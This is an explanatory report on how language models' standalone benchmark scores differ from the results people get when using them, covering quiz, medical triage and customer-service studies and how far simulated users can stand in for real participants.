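GPT-4o's users did better than Llama's in every subject, so choosing the model with the higher average single-turn score would have been correct. But in mathematics and physics, people with GPT-4o scored 7 to 21 points lower than GPT-4o did alone. Llama's users did about as well as Llama alone in four subjects. In moral scenarios they did much better than Llama alone, scoring 72% with its help and 79% without it, though the difference between those two scores is small enough to be chance.

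Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama when the models answered alone, but its users scored only 9 points higher than Llama's. The gap between users was 5 points when people had to answer before using the model. Chang and colleagues point out that such a small difference could make a cheaper model the better choice.

However, the joint scores probably understate the difference between the models, because the people who got Llama happened to be slightly better at the questions. They averaged 58% alone, compared with 55% for those who got GPT-4o. GPT-4o raised its users' accuracy by about 20 points in both conditions. Llama raised it by 8 points when people could consult it immediately and by 12 when they answered first. GPT-4o's users thus improved by 12 points more than Llama's in the first condition and 9 points more in the second.

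Whether people seem to improve on the model's score also depends on how researchers test the model alone. Many leaderboards let the model reply only with a letter, so it can't write out its calculations. With this format and five worked examples, GPT-4o scored 49% in high school mathematics, compared with 85% when it could write freely. A joint score of 70% is 21 points above the first figure and 15 below the second. The second comparison is fairer, since the model could also write freely when it talked to people.

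### What people did with the questions

Chang and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern a standard benchmark implicitly assumes, in which the person restates the question almost exactly, gets an answer and submits it. The share is low partly because the researchers stopped participants from copying and pasting the question, to imitate someone with a question in their head. A student with a worksheet on the screen would probably paste the question, and the model-alone score would then be a better guide to how well the student would do.

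To see how conversations introduce errors, the researchers looked at questions that the model alone had answered correctly all 50 times but that people got wrong with its help. In more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the right answer in only 36%, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first real message did not closely restate the question. Often it was a related but ambiguous question that left out something important, such as a number in a mathematics problem.

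People who answered before consulting the model then corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Sometimes a person got the right answer to a question that the model alone almost never solved. In nearly half of these cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation, so the person's wording may have helped. In the rest, people must have worked out the answer or guessed it, and with four options, some guesses will have been right.

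### Medical advice for the public

Medical questions are a harder test because there are no options to choose from, and a patient may not know which details matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized study with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves in the situation and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the conditions that had influenced their choice. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and a participant's list counted as correct if it included at least one of them.

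One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
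| Relevant condition comes up in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the people with a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group would. All four groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between them.

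The models' ranking when working alone was again a poor guide to their ranking with users. Llama 3 was best at naming conditions by itself and Command R+ was worst, but a relevant condition came up most often in conversations with Command R+, though its lead was small enough to be chance. Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users handled that scenario correctly.

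The comparison with the models alone may exaggerate the loss, because an answer needed only one relevant condition to count. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that lists several has more chances to include a relevant one. This doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, where people also wrote their own lists.

### Where the right answer gets lost

People may leave out facts the model needs, the model may answer unclearly or wrongly, or people may not follow good advice. In Bean and colleagues' study, a relevant condition appeared on average in 95% of answers when the models answered alone and in 69% of conversations with participants, a loss of 26 points. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one, a further loss of at least 34 points. By this rough comparison, more was lost after the model had named a relevant condition than before.

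Much of the models' advice was poor, so it would be unfair to conclude that people simply ignored good advice. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were relevant. This is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random, which suggests that participants couldn't tell the good ones from the bad. Always following the models' advice on the course of action would not have helped much, since the models alone chose correctly only 56% of the time.

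The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong earlier. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited the model's answers. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the person supplied more details. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

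In ChatBench, by contrast, when people got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own, the model had usually not given them the correct answer. The format probably explains some of the difference. A person taking a multiple-choice quiz only has to select the option that matches the model's answer, if that answer is clear, while a patient has to decide which of several plausible suggestions fits their case.

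The causes are also connected, because a vague question tends to produce a vague answer or a long list of possibilities. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests start only after someone has turned the patient's worry into a clear question. Doctors normally clarify the question themselves by asking about symptoms and history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new patients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and this conversation matched the final one in 66 cases. Models are poor at this step. On AskBench, even Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely obtained all the missing facts before it answered.

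If the main problem is that people leave out details, an interface that asks for them should help. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences are testing this in a randomized trial. According to the trial record, Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, people will use either a standard chat or a structured one meant to deal with incomplete symptoms and misread advice. Because the structured chat targets both problems at once, the trial could show whether it works but not which problem matters more.

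### Whether the pattern holds in newer studies

Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit. A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical chatbot, gives some reason for caution. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in more than half of the emergencies, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests causes some of these failures. That study had no human participants, so it can't show how well people would do with the same models.

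Other studies from 2026 found larger benefits for users. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had people without expertise answer difficult biology questions using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on many of the tests people with a model scored close to or above the model alone. This doesn't necessarily contradict the medical study, because Bean and colleagues chose common conditions that people already knew about or could look up, which made the control group hard to beat. When an internet search hardly helps, even imperfect use of a model can improve accuracy substantially.

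*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) examined assistants that look up documents before they answer. People working with an assistant were significantly more accurate than the assistant alone. As in ChatBench, a person made up for some of a weak model's shortcomings. The models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gained more from a person's help than the one with 70 billion did, and the gap between the 8-billion and 70-billion models closed. Satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy, as it was in the crosswords, because people mostly rated the better models no higher than the smallest one.

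A different approach is to have a program choose between the person's answer and the model's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested several rules for doing this. On one set of 717 items, people alone were right 46.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet alone 53.4%, and people with one form of help from Sonnet 50.2%. The best rule only matched Sonnet's 53.4%. An ideal rule that picked the right answer whenever either was right would have reached 70.4%. People and models evidently make different mistakes, but neither the people nor the rules reliably chose the right answer when the two differed.

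## Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical study with language models playing the patients. The chatbots did better with these simulated patients than with people. The results also varied less and correlated only weakly with those of the original study, so they poorly predicted the problems real users had. Even so, most multi-turn tests rely on simulated users.

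### Why most tests simulate the user

The main reason to simulate users is cost. Wang and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4 instead of human annotators cut the cost of running MINT to about 7%. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) found an even larger difference for whole conversations in *SimulatorArena*, where a tutoring session on a MATH problem cost $5.33 with a paid participant and $0.09 with a simulated student.

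Simulated users also make a test easier to repeat. A researcher can run the same program on a new model a year later, but can't easily bring back the same people. Results vary a lot from person to person, so a test with people needs many participants. Dou and colleagues had 34 cases in which two people worked on the same problem with the same model, and in 35% of them only one person reached the right answer.

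### Accuracy, realism and ranking

A good simulated user sends accurate messages, which contain the right facts and nothing the user shouldn't know. Its messages also resemble what people write, and testing models with it produces the same ranking as testing them with people. A simulated user can meet one of these criteria and fail the others. In the snowball problem, "He can make 20 snowballs per hour" is accurate, but a person might type "20 an hr". If each model handles both versions equally well, the unrealistic wording doesn't affect the ranking. A simulated user that writes like a person but gets the number wrong could make even the best model fail.

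Tests with a simulated user can also rank models correctly but get their scores wrong. If every model scores 10 points higher than it would with real people, the order stays the same, but developers will expect too much of their models in real use.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that few studies had yet directly compared how simulated and real users behave. Earlier checks usually covered only part of what a simulated user has to do.

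### What the early checks covered

Laban and Hayashi checked the simulated user's accuracy by hand and found that its mistakes hurt the tested model in fewer than 2% of the conversations they read, too few to explain an average loss of 39%. But the check doesn't show that people would reveal facts the way the simulated user does, and they say their conversations are not representative of real ones.

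They believe the loss with real users is probably larger, because people misunderstand terms, give up in frustration and may never mention some of the facts. But it could also be smaller, because their simulated user never objects to a wrong answer, as a person might, and reveals information in such small pieces that they concede the setup is unrealistic and possibly adversarial.

Wang and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's comments in MINT were as useful as human ones. Two people wrote comments at 113 points in conversations where the model had not succeeded on its first turn, and two others compared these with GPT-4's comments. The second pair found GPT-4's comment more helpful in 54.9% of cases, the human one more helpful in 8.8%, and the two equally helpful in the rest. They also judged GPT-4's wording at least as human-like as the human wording in 92% of cases.

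GPT-3.5 then read one comment and continued from these points. It solved 32.7% of the problems with human comments and 33.6% with GPT-4's, consistent with 37 and 38 of the 113 conversations. With so few conversations, the test could easily miss a true difference of several percentage points.

These results support using GPT-4 to simulate a patient teacher, but not an ordinary user. Even though the human annotators had been asked to write feedback, GPT-4's feedback was more helpful in over half of the cases. Models in MINT may therefore get better help than most users would give.

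### The eight points behind a correlation of 0.95

Svikhnushina and Pu (2023), in *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting*, replaced iEval's participants with a version of InstructGPT. They gave the model the same emotions, situations and opening messages, and had it talk to the same four bots and then rate each conversation Bad, Okay or Good. With the best prompt, its ratings correlated at 0.954 with the participants' ratings.

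This correlation was calculated from only eight data points, because Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the ratings for each bot in positive and in negative scenarios. For eight independent points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.99, but the real uncertainty is greater because each bot appears twice. The correlation also comes from the best of four prompts, and the other three gave 0.65, 0.75 and 0.89. The best prompt included three rated example conversations and instructions based on the iEval findings about participants' preferences, so it gave the model substantial information about how these people judged the bots.

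The same scoring method reached a correlation of 0.98 with third-party ratings on 2,200 conversations with 11 other chatbots. In this test, the model only read conversations that people had held. The correlation for individual conversations was 0.27, so averages over many conversations can agree well even when most single ratings are unreliable.

The simulated participant also expressed more gratitude than people did, and it prompted fewer questions from the bots. Questions made up 28% of the bots' third replies to people but only 14% of those to the simulated participant. MEED's questions seem to have annoyed people who were upset, so a simulated user that prompts fewer questions could hide that weakness.

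### Simulated students

Dou and colleagues collected 450 tutoring conversations between people and nine models, then had GPT-4o play the student. GPT-4o's messages averaged almost 90 words, compared with 15.5 for people's, and it was also too polite. The researchers then gave it a profile of a real student's habits, such as typical message length and how often the student asked for clarification. This cut its average message to 23.5 words. The rank correlation between ratings from simulated and human conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77, calculated over 27 averages (nine models at three levels of difficulty).

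GPT-4o also rated the tutors in the simulated conversations. Its ratings of the human conversations had a correlation of 0.83 with the students' own. Replacing the students as well as the raters therefore reduced the agreement only a little further.

The 0.77 may be somewhat too high, because each profile came from the same conversation whose rating the researchers were trying to reproduce. If a student often asked for clarification because the tutor was confusing, the profile would include that habit and so give the simulated student a clue about the rating.

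Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 models, including several that no participant had talked to. Simulated students reached the right answer in 90% of sessions with GPT-5 and 84% with the older GPT-4 Turbo, but in only 48% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning was set to the minimum. Without human sessions for comparison, we can't tell whether real students would have had the same trouble with Gemini.

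### Models trained to write like users

Developers train chatbots to give helpful and complete answers, which prepares them poorly for playing a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the assistant says it doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question and asks the user for it. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer in 61% of cases. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in only 20%, so a better assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user. In a mathematics test, a simulated user that answers the assistant's question could give the solution away.

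The researchers then trained a small model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 real conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the chatbot's. It offered an answer in only 6% of cases. An AI-text detector gave UserLM-8b's messages an average 80% probability of being written by a person, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o with two simulated users on 65 mathematics and coding problems, in a setup like Laban and Hayashi's. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but they did not have people play the user on the same problems. UserLM-8b also conveyed only about 76% of the information in the original task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and it added its own demands far more often. Some of the 17-point drop may therefore come from missing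 facts or altered tasks.

### Simulated customers and real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer service agent changes flight bookings or handles returns under a company's rules. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users, including UserLM-8b. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

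The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, with a success rate of up to 77.8%. These models gave more information at once and rarely showed frustration. With UserLM-8b and three other specialized models, the agent did worse than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the specialized models' difficulty following complex instructions. UserLM-8b sometimes even opened the conversation by saying it was a customer service agent, so the agent's low score doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic.

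Simulated users that wrote more like people did not necessarily produce more realistic results either. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's style, while separate groups of people scored 87.4 against one another. Yet the agent's success rates with GPT-4o were among the closest to its success rates with people. After the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the average gap in success rates between GPT-4o and people was 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 between groups of people and 14.0 between UserLM-8b and people.

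Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, show that errors can also cancel out in an average. They chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three for each number of successes, from zero to five, in five runs with simulated users. The average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated users, and it was 45.2% with people in the US. Within the six difficulty levels, however, the rates differed by 15.1 points on average. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

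Chance explains part of this. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks at the hardest level would look easier on a second try even with the same simulated user.

The gap was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, averaging 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent completed 39.4% of their tasks and 50.6% of the other group's, a difference that a test with one standard simulated user would miss.

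### How the user's behavior changes the score

Seshadri and colleagues also ran all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and different models as the simulated user. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two agents' scores could therefore differ by 9 points only because their developers used different simulated users.

What the user says, and when, can matter even more. In MINT, Wang and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the user and GPT-3.5 as the tested model but varied the feedback. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with no feedback from GPT-4.

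| Feedback from GPT-4 | Reasoning | Household tasks | Programming | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments after every step | +13.4 | +24.6 | +9.6 | +15.1 |
| Same, but GPT-4 sees the correct solution | +16.9 | −9.0 | +18.4 | +11.4 |
| Only "good" or "bad" after every step | +2.2 | +6.0 | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| Comments only on proposed solutions | +5.3 | +4.5 | +0.7 | +4.1 |

A researcher could thus report that feedback adds either 3 points or 15 for the same model and problems. People who use a chatbot often see only the proposed solution, so 4 points may be closer to what their comments would add. Giving GPT-4 the correct solution improved results in reasoning and programming but worsened them in the household tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 gave confusing advice when the model had already taken a different approach from the solution's.

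Randomness in the user's messages can also make a model look less consistent than it is. When Laban and Hayashi lowered only the simulated user's temperature, from 1 to 0, GPT-4o-mini's unreliability fell from 49.8 to 38.5 points and GPT-4o's fell from 41.0 to 35.8. The estimates are noisy, since GPT-4o-mini's unreliability was even lower, at 31.7 points, when the user's temperature was 0.5.

Better instructions may not be enough to make a simulated user realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act more like the people in their study and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap in the agent's success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

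### What researchers should disclose

Bias in the simulated user is a particular problem when researchers compare single-turn and multi-turn scores. Only the multi-turn score depends on the user, so the difference between the scores includes all of the bias. When researchers compare two models using the same simulated user, some of the bias may cancel out, unless one model handles that user's habits better.

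Researchers should publish the exact model that played the user, along with its instructions and temperature. They should also state whether the simulated user had the answer, how it decided what to reveal, whether it objected to mistakes and what ended the conversation. They should check conversations by hand and report how often the simulated user made errors and how many of those errors affected the score. Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several user models.

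Several simulated users can share the same bias, so claims about real users still need to be tested with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers can then report whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. They should also say who the people were and whether they had a real problem to solve. The participants in both τ-bench studies acted out assigned tasks, and customers with their own money at stake may behave differently.

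People can also show whether a test's definition of success makes sense. In τ-bench, a program checks whether the final database matches the expected result. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may have misjudged what the agent had done, but the program also can't distinguish an agent that failed from one that correctly refused a request that broke the rules.
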